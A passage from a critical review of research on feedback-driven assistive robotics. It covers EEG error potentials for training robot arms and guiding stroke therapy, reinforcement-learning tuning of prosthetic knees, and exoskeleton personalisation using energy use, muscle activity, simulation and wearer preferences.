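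A bigger problem is that the researchers trained the learner before each person's session, using three examples of each gesture recorded from somebody else, with simulated perfect feedback. In the simplified example above, three attempts are exactly enough to find the right action. The brain signals may therefore have mostly preserved what the learner already knew. The best evidence that the arm can learn the gestures from brain signals alone comes from one participant, who also trained it in a single session without this head start. Kim and colleagues report that learning was stable in that session, with a balanced accuracy of 85%.

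It is also unclear how well the method would work with more gestures and movements. With ten of each, the robot would make about 90 mistakes just by trying every wrong combination once. That would tire the user, and Kim and colleagues expect frequent mistakes to weaken the error potentials.

### A simulated arm and replayed brain signals

Picking up an object takes a long series of movements, and a user might dislike some of them only slightly. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* describes an attempt to give graded feedback on such a task. A simulated Kinova arm, a type of lightweight robot arm, had to pick up a red can and put it down at a marked spot without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. A decoder estimated the probability $p$ that the observer had noticed an error, and the arm received the reward

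$$r = 1 - p$$

in addition to rewards for finishing the task and penalties for collisions.

With this formula, a probability of 0.55 gives a reward of 0.45 and a probability of 0.95 gives 0.05, so uncertain readings have less influence than they would with yes-or-no labels. But a probability of 0.95 can result from either a serious mistake or an unusually clear signal from the observer's brain, so the reward doesn't necessarily measure how bad the movement was.

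The researchers compared three rewards for the arm. The sparse reward depended only on success and collisions. The dense reward also depended on how close the arm stayed to an ideal path that the researchers had worked out beforehand. The third reward used the brain signals. The table shows the results for the last third of training, with standard deviations for the success rates.

| Reward | Success rate | Path efficiency (1 is best) | Deviation from ideal path |
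|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 0% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Brain signals | 39 ± 39% | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Dense | 54 ± 45% | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The brain signals clearly helped, as the arm never succeeded in this period with the sparse reward. The paper calls the results comparable to those with the dense reward, but this overstates the similarity, given a gap of 15 percentage points. It attributes the less efficient paths to people preferring an arm to keep its distance from obstacles, even if it takes longer. That is plausible, but nobody measured this preference.

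To train the simulated arm, the researchers replayed EEG recordings to the decoder from an earlier experiment by Ehrlich and Cheng, in which 12 people watched a real robot do unexpected things. Nobody watched the simulated arm itself. Suzie Kim's thesis reports the same simulated-arm experiment with the same data, so it doesn't count as a second result.

The paper doesn't explain how the program chose which recording to replay after each movement. If it chose at random, the reward would have been unrelated to the arm's behaviour and couldn't have helped. Presumably, then, the program replayed an "error" recording when the arm made a wrong movement, which means it could already detect wrong movements. If so, the experiment shows that an arm can learn from feedback as noisy as a real decoder's, but not that it can learn from a person anything the program couldn't already detect.

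When tested on people whose recordings it hadn't trained on, the decoder was still right 70 to 90% of the time for most of them. A patient might therefore be able to skip calibration.

The researchers also tested different weights for the brain signals and found that 0.7 worked better than the default of 0.1. They suggest starting with a low weight and raising it during training, whereas in the grid games and the pulse experiments the human signal faded out. Fading can make sense if the signal only helps the agent find the goal, because the agent can eventually do without it. But if the signal carries a preference that the task reward leaves out, such as keeping clear of the cereal box, fading it out would teach the agent to ignore that preference.

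### Training an arm with people watching

Vukelić, Bui and colleagues (2023), in *Combining brain-computer interfaces with deep reinforcement learning for robot training*, did have people watch the arm they were training. The simulated arm carried a yellow block past a wall to a red target. Of the six people in the training experiment, three gave feedback through EEG and three pressed one key for correct movements and another for incorrect ones. Each person provided 1,000 labels, and a small network learned from them which movements that person would approve of. As in the work of Akinola's group, that network then guided a second agent's early exploration.

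The final scores in the table combine how often the arm reached the target with how direct its path was. To imitate a bad decoder, the researchers also trained a version on each keyboard user's labels with 30% of the key presses misread.

| Feedback | Score for each person |
|---|---|
| Brain signals | 0.59, 0.33, 0.60 |
| Key presses | 0.65, 0.62, 0.63 |
| Key presses with 30% misread | 0.69, 0.48, 0.67 |
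| None, sparse reward only | 0.23 |

Two of the three people who used EEG trained the arm almost as well as the keyboard users. Strangely, the best of the three had the worst decoder, with an AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing. The other two had decoder AUCs of 0.77 (score 0.59) and 0.65 (score 0.33).

One explanation is that the measured AUC was too low. It was based on about 60 movements per person, half of them errors, which gives a standard error of roughly 0.075, so the true value could easily have been above 0.6. Another explanation is that the labels hardly mattered, and almost any network that kept the arm moving in a consistent direction would have helped it find the target. Training a network on random labels would have tested this, but Vukelić and colleagues don't report doing so. With three people, the experiment shows that live training is feasible but provides little evidence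 about how accurate the decoder must be.

The observers' task was also artificial. Before each movement, the program calculated the correct direction and showed it with a green arrow. The observers only had to notice whether the arm followed the arrow, so they contributed no knowledge of their own, whereas the users in Kim and colleagues' experiment supplied the intention themselves.

For patients, the most useful part of the study may be its separate comparison of EEG caps. Standard caps need conductive gel, which takes time to apply and wash out, so a dry cap would be much easier to use every day. Vukelić and colleagues tested a gel cap on nine people and a dry cap on seven others. The best decoder was less accurate with the dry cap (AUC 0.84) than with the gel cap (AUC 0.91). Reducing the gel cap from 64 electrodes to 16 made no difference.

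*Aligning Humans and Robots* cites a 2021 paper by Batzianoulis and colleagues on customising the skills of assistive arms. They used error potentials to relabel movements after the arm had made them.

### Giving a patient only the help they need

Recovery after a stroke depends on practice, and the patient's own effort seems to matter. A robot that does all the work may therefore achieve little, but a weak patient may be unable to finish a single exercise without help. Assist-as-needed therapy is a compromise in which the robot helps only as much as the patient requires, though that amount is difficult to determine.

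Existing machines mostly base their help on movement and force. According to *Multimodal closed-loop strategies for gait recovery after spinal cord injury and stroke*, powered leg orthoses normally work this way, and control by signals from the nervous system has not been a main focus of research. The arm exoskeleton in *Intelligent Robot-Aided, Task-Oriented Physiotherapy Method for Upper Limb Rehabilitation* adjusts its help to the patient's performance, including how closely they follow the intended path and whether they compensate with other parts of the body. Other robots use the patient's muscle activity, but a patient who can barely move may produce too little of it.

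Kumar, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Error-Related Negativity-Based Robot-Assisted Stroke Rehabilitation System*, propose using the patient's sense of failure instead to set how much the robot helps. The robot would start each exercise with a basic level of help, $x$. If the decoder detected an error potential, the robot would raise its help to $x + 1$ until the patient reached the target, then return to $x$. If the patient completed almost the whole exercise at level $x$, the system would lower $x$, move the target further away, or both.

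Suppose a patient tries to raise an arm to 90 degrees but gets stuck at 60. The patient realises the attempt has failed, the decoder detects this, and the robot lifts the arm the rest of the way. Some weeks later, the patient gets to 85 degrees before needing extra help. The robot then gives less help from the start, or the system raises the target to 100 degrees, so the exercise stays difficult.

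This isn't reinforcement learning, because the designers write the rule in advance, but it uses the same signal in place of explicit advice.

The weakest part of the proposal is that the system's camera, which tracks the arm, can already detect when the arm has stopped short of the target. A brain signal would add something only if it could distinguish a patient who has given up from one who is pausing or still trying. That distinction would be valuable because helping too early takes away the effort that drives recovery, but Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether brain signals can provide it.

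### Decoding a failed exercise

They haven't built the system either. They tested whether a decoder could recognise failure in 12 healthy people with an average age of 23, though a recording fault left only 11 to analyse. Each person raised and lowered their clasped hands 48 times, trying to finish before a screen announced "Time's up!" Participants had 15 seconds in 26 trials, which was plenty, and 2 to 4 seconds in 18, which was too little. The other four trials lasted 9 to 10 seconds, to make the deadline harder to predict. The experiment did not involve a robot, so the loop was not closed.

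The decoder distinguished failed from completed exercises with 82% accuracy, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common outcome. In the failed trials, the participants' arms were still moving when the message appeared, and the message came surprisingly early, whereas in the completed trials their arms were at rest. Movement and surprise both affect EEG, so the decoder may have relied partly on them, and this experiment can't separate their effects from those of recognizing an error.

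A real patient wouldn't see a "Time's up!" message, so the decoder would have to find the error potential without a signal marking when it occurs. Kumar and colleagues tested this by sliding a half-second window along the recordings of failed trials. The decoder detected 32% of the failures at the right moment, missed 64%, and raised a false alarm beforehand in 4%.

They stress that correct detections were 8.5 times as common as false ones. But each test covered only about two seconds before the error. If false alarms are equally likely throughout a 15-second exercise, about a quarter of exercises would have one:

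$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{15/2} \approx 0.25$$

The headline score for this test, 47%, is also flattering. Kumar and colleagues devised the measure themselves:

$$CD \times \bigl(1 - ID + \log(1 + ND)\bigr)$$

where $CD$, $ID$ and $ND$ are the shares of correct detections, incorrect detections and failures with no detection. The logarithm is a concession for staying silent instead of raising a false alarm, and because the decoder missed so many failures, it lifts the score well above the 32% it caught. A live version might do worse still, because the researchers removed some of the noise from the recordings by hand.

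They suggest working around missed detections by timing the help according to a moving average of past detections. For example, if detections have come 6 seconds into the exercise on average and the latest came after 4, the robot might next step in after 5.4 seconds. This would smooth out mistakes, but the robot would then be responding to the patient's earlier attempts, when much of the appeal of a brain signal is that it could show what the patient needs now.

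### Error potentials after a stroke

Error potentials can help in stroke therapy only if people still produce usable ones after a stroke. Three years earlier, *Error-Related Neural Responses Recorded by Electroencephalography During Post-stroke Rehabilitation Movements* (Kumar, Fang and colleagues, 2019) had tested the same exercise with 15 patients between 11 and 113 days after a stroke. In the 13 who could be analysed, the average brain response differed clearly between failed and completed exercises, with the largest differences at about 135 and 410 milliseconds after the deadline. The study didn't try to decode responses to single attempts, which a robot would need to do. Four patients managed only one of the two sessions because their muscles tired.

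Usama, Niazi and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Error-Related Potentials in Stroke Patients from EEG*, decoded single brain responses to errors from 25 people with stroke. They told participants that a computer was reading their brain signals to recognise attempted hand and foot movements. After each attempt, the computer showed a green tick or a red cross, but it actually chose between them at random, showing the cross 30% of the time. Each person made 400 attempts on each of two days, about a month apart.

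The researchers tried a neural network and a simpler linear classifier. The table shows how often each was right, where guessing gives 50%.

| Decoder trained on | Neural network | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Same person, same day | 90% | 69% |
| Same person, other day | 62–63% | 68% |
| Other people with stroke | 61–66% | 67–72% |

The network's 90% accuracy is impressive, but a session took two and a half to three hours, and the network would need new data every day. The linear classifier's accuracy of about 70% is probably a better guide to what a clinic could expect, because it hardly depended on whose data the researchers used or when they recorded it. The decoder in the disappointing simulations by Luo's group was about as accurate.

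Accuracy wasn't related to how badly the stroke had affected the person's movement, so error potentials may be no harder to detect in the patients who most need help. But Usama and colleagues also cite studies in which these potentials were smaller after a stroke or other brain injury.

A second paper by Usama, Niazi and colleagues, *Single-Trial Classification of Error-Related Potentials in People with Motor Disabilities* (2022), used the same method on ten people with cerebral palsy and eight with an amputation. Same-day accuracy was 84% for cerebral palsy and 87% for amputation. It was 85% for stroke, but those recordings came from the first study, so they don't independently confirm its result.

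A weakness of both studies is that a red cross looks different from a green tick, so a decoder could partly have learned to recognise which symbol the person was looking at. For people with cerebral palsy, a decoder using only electrodes at the back of the head, over the visual areas, was right 78% of the time. Usama and colleagues think this is because error signals spread across the scalp, which is also possible. Swapping the symbols' meanings for half of the participants would help to separate the two explanations.

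The signal may also depend on the patient's state of mind. Usama and colleagues point out that people who don't expect to succeed may react less to failure, and such low expectations seem likely to be common in early therapy. In *The influence of psychological and cognitive states on error-related negativity*, Kumar, Fang and Pirogova (2021) argue that researchers need to understand such effects before they build a therapy robot around the signal.

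### Thirteen studies in nine years

Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy (2026), in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, searched four databases in October 2025 for studies that used error potentials to improve how people and robots work together. They found 13 studies, published over nine years and all conducted in laboratories. Average decoding accuracy ranged from 54% to 87%. In most of the studies, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20 to 35% of trials. That error rate is convenient for recording brain signals but far too high for a robot that someone depends on.

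Two of the studies suggest that error potentials could be hard to detect in long stroke therapy sessions, because the exercises are demanding and repetitive. In one study, mental arithmetic weakened people's responses to a robot's mistakes. In the other, responses shrank in people who became bored during the second half of the task.

The 13 studies include the experiment by Kim and colleagues and two with assistive wheelchairs. In the first wheelchair study, the user chose a destination in a virtual environment, and the wheelchair planned a new route if the user's brain response showed that it was heading for an obstacle. The decoder was right 79% of the time. This could suit someone who can't reach a joystick but can see an obstacle that the wheelchair's sensors have missed.

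The review leaves out rehabilitation, so its count doesn't show how often researchers have tried error potentials with patients. Its reference list includes a 2024 design by Soriano-Segura and colleagues, who used error potentials to reduce false activations of a leg exoskeleton, and a 2012 paper by Spüler and colleagues, who used them in real time to improve a brain-controlled speller for people with severe motor impairments. A speller can delete the last letter as soon as it detects an error, without having to learn from it.

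## Gait, muscle effort and energy use as feedback for prostheses and exoskeletons

Steps are easier to measure than error-related potentials, which are hard to detect in a single attempt. Sensors in an artificial knee can record the joint's angle throughout each stride, and the wearer's breathing and muscle activity show how hard they are working. People produce these reactions without judging anything, so a machine can keep collecting them for as long as the person can walk. However, a stride isn't labelled as right or wrong, so someone has to define what counts as a good one.

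### Twelve settings in every stride

People who have lost a leg above the knee can wear a prosthesis with a motorised knee, but its settings have to suit each wearer. Clinicians and researchers mostly adjust these settings by hand. *Human-prosthesis cooperation* (2022) points out that this is slow, may be inaccurate, and becomes impractical as the number of settings grows.

Yue Wen, Jennie Si, Helen Huang and colleagues have developed a way to adjust the knee by reinforcement learning. Li, Wen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Expedited Impedance Tuning of a Robotic Prosthesis for Personalized Gait Assistance*, give the fullest account of how it works. The knee behaves like a spring with a damper. Its motor produces the torque

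$$\tau = K(\theta_e - \theta) - C\omega$$

where $\theta$ is the angle of the knee and $\omega$ is how fast the angle is changing. The stiffness $K$ sets how strongly the motor pulls the knee towards the rest angle $\theta_e$, and the damping $C$ sets how strongly it resists movement. These three settings together are the knee's impedance.

A stride has four phases. The knee bends slightly and straightens while the foot is on the ground, then bends further and straightens again as the leg swings forward. Each phase has its own stiffness, damping and rest angle, so there are twelve settings. A separate policy for each phase adjusts its three settings.

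The state consists of two errors. The first, $e_P$, is the difference in degrees between the knee's peak angle in that phase and a target taken from people without an amputation. The second, $e_D$, is the difference between the actual and target duration of the phase, as a share of the whole stride. The action is a change to each of the three settings. Instead of earning a reward, the policy pays a cost:

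$$g = \left(\frac{e_P}{8}\right)^2 + 0.5\left(\frac{e_D}{0.24}\right)^2 + 0.01\left(u_K^2 + u_\theta^2 + u_C^2\right)$$

Each $u$ is the change to one setting, scaled so that the largest allowed change is ±1. The last term discourages large changes. The policy learns to minimise the sum of present and future costs, with a discount factor of 0.9.

### One update with numbers

Here is a made-up example. In the phase when the leg swings forward and the knee bends, the target is 64 degrees but the knee reaches only 56. The phase also lasts too long, by 6% of the stride. The errors therefore cost

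$$\left(\frac{-8}{8}\right)^2 + 0.5\left(\frac{0.06}{0.24}\right)^2 = 1.03$$

To choose an adjustment, the program uses a value function $Q$, which estimates the total future cost of each possible change. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that $Q$ depends only on the scaled peak error $x = e_P/8$ and the change in rest angle $u$:

$$Q(x,u) = 1.5x^2 + 0.8xu + 0.5u^2$$

This is lowest when $u = -0.8x$. With $x = -1$, $u$ is 0.8, and since the largest change allowed in this phase is one degree, the program raises the rest angle by 0.8 degrees. If the stiffness is 0.5 newton-metres per degree, the motor pushes the knee towards bending with an extra 0.4 newton-metres throughout the phase.

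The wearer then takes four strides with the new setting, and the program averages the measurements to smooth out variation between strides. Suppose the knee now reaches 58 degrees and the phase is too long by only 4%. The program scores these errors at 0.58, and the next correction is 0.6 degrees. The corrections get smaller as the knee approaches its target, and the program stops once the errors in all four phases are within 1.5 degrees and 3% for eight of ten updates.

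The program learns the coefficients of $Q$ from its record of errors, adjustments and costs. The full version has two errors and three adjustments, so it needs only 15 coefficients per phase. A few minutes of walking can therefore be enough, whereas a neural network would need far more data. The researchers also require $Q$ never to be negative, because costs never are, which rules out some of the bad fits that small samples produce.

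### Minutes of walking with and without an amputation

Wen and colleagues published the first version in 2019. NC State's *Reinforcement Learning Expedites ‘Tuning’ of Robotic Prosthetics* reports that they tested it on one able-bodied person and one person with an amputation, who walked on a treadmill at a fixed speed. Tuning took an average of 300 strides, or about 10 minutes, whereas Huang says a clinician may need half a day.

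Li and colleagues tried to shorten the process by first training the policy on earlier recordings. They tested two men with above-knee amputations and two able-bodied men, who wore the prosthesis on an L-shaped adapter. The table shows how many four-stride updates each trial took when the policy started from scratch and when it had already trained on the same man's recordings.

| Wearer | From scratch | After training on recordings |
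|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied man, three comparisons | 126, 94, 111 | 39, 43, 42 |
| Man with an amputation, one comparison | 53 | 28 |

Prior training saved an average of 58 updates, or about seven minutes of walking. However, the recordings contained 105 earlier updates from the same man, which would have taken longer to collect than the time saved. Prior training therefore saves time overall only if a clinic can reuse a policy many times or borrow one from somebody else.

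In one test, the second man with an amputation started with a policy trained on an able-bodied man. The policy needed no further learning in three of the four phases, and tuning took 72 updates, or about nine minutes. But in the remaining phase, it repeatedly made the settings worse until the knee's peak angle was 12 degrees off target and a safety rule restored the original settings. Someone who depends on a prosthesis would have to put up with such episodes while it learns, which is a good reason for both the safety rule and training beforehand.

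### A commercial knee on a short walkway

*Personalization of a Commercial Powered Knee Prosthesis Under Clinically Realistic Conditions* (Liu, Sverrisson and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, which used the Power Knee, made by the Icelandic company Össur. Two of the researchers work for Össur. The program couldn't change the knee's internal impedance, so it adjusted four settings that prosthetists already use, once every six strides. It learned its policy from 150 updates with one man on a treadmill.

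Three other men without disabilities then wore the knee on an adapter and walked back and forth on a five-metre walkway, as patients do in a clinic. All four trials reached their targets after 8 to 18 updates and 1.7 to 4.2 minutes of walking. In the three trials that shared the same target, the knee's peak bend during the swing was 17 to 21 degrees off target at the start and 1 to 4 degrees off at the end. One man stumbled early in both of his trials, but the settings recovered by the next update.

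Three of the four trials ended before the program was due to update its policy, so in those trials it adjusted the knee in response to the new wearer's gait but didn't learn from it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the men may have walked alike, or that the relation between the settings and the knee's movement hardly depends on the wearer. If the second explanation is right, the policy has mostly learned how the knee works, and a clinic could use one policy for many patients. That remains to be tested, because nobody with an amputation took part.

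The fixed target is a bigger limitation than the speed of tuning. In all these experiments, researchers chose the target knee motion in advance and used the wearer's gait only to measure how far the knee was from it. Huang acknowledged in 2019 that the team had considered neither the symmetry of the gait nor the user's preference. A person might feel safer with a straighter knee, but the program would treat the difference as an error and correct it.

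In a later version, *Reinforcement Learning Enabled Automatic Impedance Control of a Robotic Knee Prosthesis*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2021) had the artificial knee copy the wearer's other knee instead of a standard gait. They tested this in simulation and on two able-bodied people. Copying may be less suitable for someone who has learned to compensate for a missing leg with the sound one. Wen, Li and colleagues, in *Wearer-Prosthesis Interaction for Symmetrical Gait*, used the learning program to study how the knee's mechanics affect walking symmetry.

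### Measuring effort through breathing

An exoskeleton has no missing joint to imitate, so researchers usually judge it by how much energy it saves the wearer. Muscles need oxygen to release energy, and a mask can measure how much oxygen a person takes in and how much carbon dioxide they breathe out. Yuan, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Staged Multi-Agent Training for Human–Exoskeleton Co-Adaptation*, convert these measurements into watts per kilogram of body mass $m$:

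$$P = \frac{0.278\,x + 0.075\,y}{m}$$

where $x$ is the oxygen taken in and $y$ the carbon dioxide breathed out, both in millilitres per minute. For example, a 70 kg person who takes in 900 ml of oxygen and breathes out 760 ml of carbon dioxide per minute uses 4.39 W/kg. If the same person uses 1.22 W/kg while standing still, walking itself costs 3.17 W/kg.

When an exoskeleton changes its assistance, the muscles' energy demand changes at once, but oxygen uptake takes a few minutes to settle. Individual breaths also vary a good deal. Yuan and colleagues therefore had people walk for six minutes in each condition and averaged only the last two. At that rate, comparing 20 settings would take two hours of walking. Six-minute measurements are still noisy. When the same people repeated a walk without the exoskeleton later in the session, their energy use differed by an average of 6.9%, so one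 measurement of each setting can't reliably show which of two similar settings is better.

Human-in-the-loop optimization tries to find good settings with as few of these measurements as possible. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues optimized ankle assistance with an evolution strategy. This method tests a batch of settings near its current best estimate, ranks them by energy use, and moves the estimate towards the better ones. A year later, Ding and colleagues applied Bayesian optimization to a soft suit that assists the hips. This method fits a curve to the results so far, estimates the curve's uncertainty at each point, and then tests a setting that seems promising or whose result is still uncertain.

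Both methods are optimisers, not reinforcement learning. They search for the one setting that works best for one person. The program for the artificial knee instead learns a policy that picks an adjustment for each error it might encounter. The policy can correct the knee again when the wearer's gait changes, but an optimiser would have to repeat much of its search. According to Liu and colleagues, optimisers have reduced the energy people use to walk with exoskeletons but haven't beaten standard settings for people who use prostheses. They think this is probably because people keep adapting to the device, so the best setting changes during the search.

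In *Personalizing exoskeleton assistance while walking in the real world* (2022), Slade and colleagues write that human-in-the-loop optimization has produced the largest improvements in walking performance, but that it needs equipment available only in laboratories. They instead used wearable sensor data to personalise the assistance during everyday walking.

Heart rate is another possible substitute. It is easier to measure than breathing but still responds too slowly for short tasks. *Adaptive hip exoskeleton control using heart rate feedback reduces oxygen cost* (2025) describes a 6 kg hip exoskeleton that varied its assistance with the wearer's heart rate on a route that included stairs and an escalator. Wearers used less oxygen with the assistance on than with it off in every part of the route. During the indoor warm-up and on the stairs, however, they used no less oxygen than when they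 walked without the device. The stairs took about 15 seconds, which was too short for the assistance to adapt.

### Faster signals from single muscles

Electromyography (EMG) uses electrodes on the skin to detect a muscle's electrical activity within a fraction of a second, so a program could compare two settings after a few strides instead of several minutes. Researchers usually express this activity as a percentage of its level during the strongest contraction the person can manage.

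To combine several muscles into one cost, researchers often add up the squares of their activations $a_i$:

$$J = \sum_i a_i^2$$

If one muscle works at 40% of its maximum and another at 10%, the cost is $0.16 + 0.01 = 0.17$. If an exoskeleton shifts the load so that both work at 25%, the cost falls to 0.125, although the two activations still add up to 50%. This cost function therefore favours sharing the work between muscles. With electrodes on only the first muscle, the saving would look even larger, because the second muscle's extra work would not be measured.

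*Simulating ideal assistive devices to reduce the metabolic cost of walking* (2017) justifies using this kind of cost function in place of energy use because it is easier to compute and muscle activity correlates well with energy use. It also warns that people may walk differently with assistance, which could increase the load on their joints. Measuring EMG from a few muscles or whole-body energy use might not reveal that increase.

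### A simulated wearer

If each measurement takes minutes, a learning program can try thousands of actions on a simulated body but not on a person. In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, a 2024 *Nature* paper, S. Luo and colleagues trained a simulated person and a hip exoskeleton together, with a reward that favoured low muscle activation, and then put the finished policy on a real device. Yuan and colleagues report that the policy lowered the energy used in walking by 24.3% compared with not wearing a device. This is well above the 14% saving that Medrano and colleagues gave in 2022 for the best exoskeletons.

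Training both policies at once can be unstable, because each keeps changing the conditions that the other is adapting to. Yuan and colleagues, at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, divided the training into four stages. A simulated person with 26 muscles first learned to walk, then to walk with the weight of the unpowered exoskeleton. In the third stage, the person's policy stayed fixed while the exoskeleton learned when to push. In the fourth, both policies learned together.

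In that stage, the exoskeleton's main reward for each hip was

$$r = 0.3\,u\omega - 0.15\,u^2 - 2\max(0,\,|u| - 0.8)^2$$

where $u$ is the torque as a share of the maximum and $\omega$ is the hip's speed, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The first term rewards pushing in the direction in which the leg is already moving. The others discourage unnecessary force. If the leg is swinging forward at full speed, a torque of 0.8 earns 0.144 and full torque earns only 0.07. The same torque of 0.8 against the movement costs 0.336. The reward is highest at a torque of about 0.81, close to the peak of 0.83 that the policy learned.

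Without the third stage, the exoskeleton learned to apply almost no torque, because zero torque carried no penalty. The simulated cars that maximised predicted calm did so in a similar way, by hardly moving.

A second paper, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (Yuan, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), used a much more detailed body model with 304 muscle elements and varied its size, strength and gait. It also replaced the direct reward for pushing with the estimated energy use of the hip muscles. Eight healthy adults aged 18 to 44 tested both policies on a treadmill in the same session. The table shows the energy they used for walking, minus what they used at rest.

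| Condition | Energy use (W/kg) | Compared with unpowered device | Compared with no device |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exoskeleton | 3.11 | | |
| Unpowered exoskeleton | 3.51 | | +13.1% |
| Staged training (August 2026) | 2.83 | −19.7% | −9.1% |
| Energy-based reward (October 2026) | 2.89 | −18.3% | −7.4% |

Both policies worked without any adjustment for the individual, which is impressive because neither had been used on a real person before. But the effort of carrying the device offset much of the benefit. It weighs 5.94 kg, almost twice as much as the one in the *Nature* study. Two of the eight people used more energy with the energy-based policy than without an exoskeleton, and its average saving of 7.4% wasn't statistically significant, though the staged policy's 9.1% was. The second paper doesn't independently confirm the first, because both use the same people and the same unassisted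 measurements.

Participants also walked differently with the staged policy, as their range of movement at the hip grew from 44 to 62 degrees. The August paper describes the normal gait pattern as preserved, whereas the October paper calls a similar increase an altered gait and says it may account for part of the saving. The October description seems more accurate for a change of this size. The change could be harmless in healthy adults, but a physiotherapist would want to know how it affects the joints of somebody with a weak leg.

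This is reinforcement learning in the full sense, with a policy that acts 50 times a second and learns from the consequences. But all the feedback comes from the simulated body, not from the wearer's reactions. The wearer's breathing is used only afterwards, to check whether the simulation was right. People whose muscles respond unusually, such as after a stroke, may differ most from the simulated body, and the training has no way to correct for that.

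### Replaying a real person's steps

Le, Posh and colleagues (2026), in *A Replay-Constrained Simulation Framework for Personalization of Powered Knee–Ankle Prosthesis Controllers*, recorded three people with above-knee amputations as each walked for three minutes on a prosthesis with a motorised knee and ankle. A simulator then replayed each person's recorded hip movement and ground forces while a policy tried different stiffness, damping and rest angles at both joints. The researchers didn't have to model the person's muscles or brain.

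Training took 16 to 29 hours on a computer. The researchers estimate that the same training on the prosthesis would have taken 15 to 26 hours of walking. The wearers then tried only the best few policies. The reward, which measured how closely joint movement matched that of able-bodied people, was 42 to 59% higher than with the standard controller. Learning directly on the wearer, starting from the standard controller, made the gait worse for two of the three wearers. Among the studies of people with amputations, this is the strongest evidence for training in simulation first.

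The method assumes that the hip keeps moving the same way when the knee and ankle change. Le and colleagues checked this for walking on level ground at one speed, and it seems reasonable for small adjustments. The assumption would become less reliable as the person gets used to the new settings over days or weeks. Like the earlier knee experiments, this experiment aims for an average able-bodied gait, so a 59% higher reward doesn't mean the wearer was 59% better off.

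### Rewriting the controller after a trial

A study of an elbow exoskeleton shows that muscle signals and the wearer's opinion can disagree. In *Recursive Self-Improvement of Exoskeleton Assistance Policies through Human-in-the-Loop Feedback*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had language models write the program that controls the device. After each trial, the model received the wearer's muscle activity, whether he had completed the task, and his comments on the assistance, then revised the program or kept it. The model rewrites code based on a report instead of adjusting a policy to earn more reward, so this isn't reinforcement learning. The feedback also mixes reactions with explicit advice.

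The only participant was a healthy 20-year-old man. He curled a 2 kg dumbbell, lifted a box onto a table and carried a 17.5 kg bag of water, using programs from five models. Three of the first programs interfered so much when he lowered the dumbbell that he couldn't complete the curls. After one round of feedback, he completed every task with every program. Ma and colleagues report only this one round, although the paper's title refers to repeated self-improvement.

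His comments often didn't match his muscle activity. While he carried the water, activity in both biceps was lower with all five revised programs than without the exoskeleton, but he was highly dissatisfied with three of them. Activity in his right triceps rose with four of the five, so measuring only the biceps would have made the assistance look better than it was. During the dumbbell curls, one GPT model's first program cut triceps activity by 39% and its revised program by only 21%, yet he preferred the revised one because the first had felt abrupt and too strong.

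The study tested one man, apparently with one trial per program, so the exact percentages mean little. But a program that minimised only muscle activity would have kept the version he liked less. The study also shows a safety problem that neither kind of feedback had revealed. When the man dropped the bag of water early in the task, the exoskeleton kept assisting him as if he were still lifting it.

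### Asking which setting feels better

The treadmill experiment by Medrano and colleagues showed that people are poor judges of their own energy use, but only they can say whether a device feels comfortable or supportive. A clinician can also make good use of a few comments. In *A Clinical Tuning Framework for Continuous Kinematic and Impedance Control* (2025), a prosthetist used clinical experience and the patient's feedback to adjust a powered leg for a person with an above-knee amputation. According to Le and colleagues, this kind of manual tuning takes about 20 minutes and 8 to 13 attempts. That is much less than half a day, so the advantage of automatic tuning partly depends on how good the clinician's software is.

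Comparing two settings is usually easier than giving a score, but each answer contains little information, and the wearer has to try each setting before comparing it. Testing takes even longer when the best setting depends on walking speed, because a program that treats each speed separately has to start again at every new speed. *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization* (Baek, Park and Kim, 2026) aims to reduce the number of settings a person must test by using answers from one speed to predict preferences at another.

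Their model gives every setting an unknown utility, a number for how much the wearer likes it. If setting A has a utility $\Delta$ higher than setting B, the wearer prefers A with probability

$$P(\text{A}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.15}{0.20}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a difference of 0.35, the wearer picks A 84% of the time, reports a tie 15% of the time, and picks B less than 1% of the time. The model also assumes that utilities at similar speeds are similar. With the values that the researchers used in their simulations, the utilities of the same setting have a correlation of 0.61 at neighbouring speeds and 0.14 at the slowest and fastest of three speeds. An answer at 1.25 metres per second therefore says a fair amount about preferences at 1.5, but an answer at 1.0 says much less.

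Nine healthy adults took part. Six used an ankle exoskeleton and six used an elbow exoskeleton, including three who used both. In the ankle study, each person tried 101 settings at each of three speeds, rated each one and compared it with the one before. The researchers then checked how well the model could reconstruct a person's preferences from a few of these answers. When the model shared information between speeds, it needed five settings per speed to do as well as it did with about eight without sharing, a reduction of 37%. For the elbow, where the conditions differed in load and fatigue, the reduction was 17%.

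Over three speeds, a 37% reduction means testing 15 settings instead of about 24. That could make a session short enough for a patient to finish, but Baek and colleagues haven't tested the method on patients or used the model to choose settings while somebody wears the device. They measured accuracy against the same kind of model fitted to all of a person's answers, so the results show how quickly the model approaches its own final estimate, not whether the wearer ends up happier. When a comparison contradicted a participant's ratings, the participant had to answer again until the two agreed, which probably made the answers more consistent than they would be in everyday use.

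However, in simulations where preferences at different speeds were unrelated, sharing across speeds made the model do worse than one that treated each speed separately. This may matter more for patients than for healthy people, because a patient who feels secure at a slow walk might be afraid of falling at a slightly faster one and want a completely different kind of help.

### When a patient should work harder

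Reducing effort is a sensible goal for a hiker with a heavy pack or a worker who lifts boxes all day. It is also reasonable for people with an amputation, since exercise won't restore the missing knee. But even for them, the setting that uses the least energy may not be comfortable or safe. When Yuan and colleagues tested their energy-based policy on people, they limited the torque to 12 newton-metres, down from 18 in simulation, partly for comfort and partly to stop the device from wobbling. They had to set this limit by hand because the reward didn't account for comfort or wobbling.

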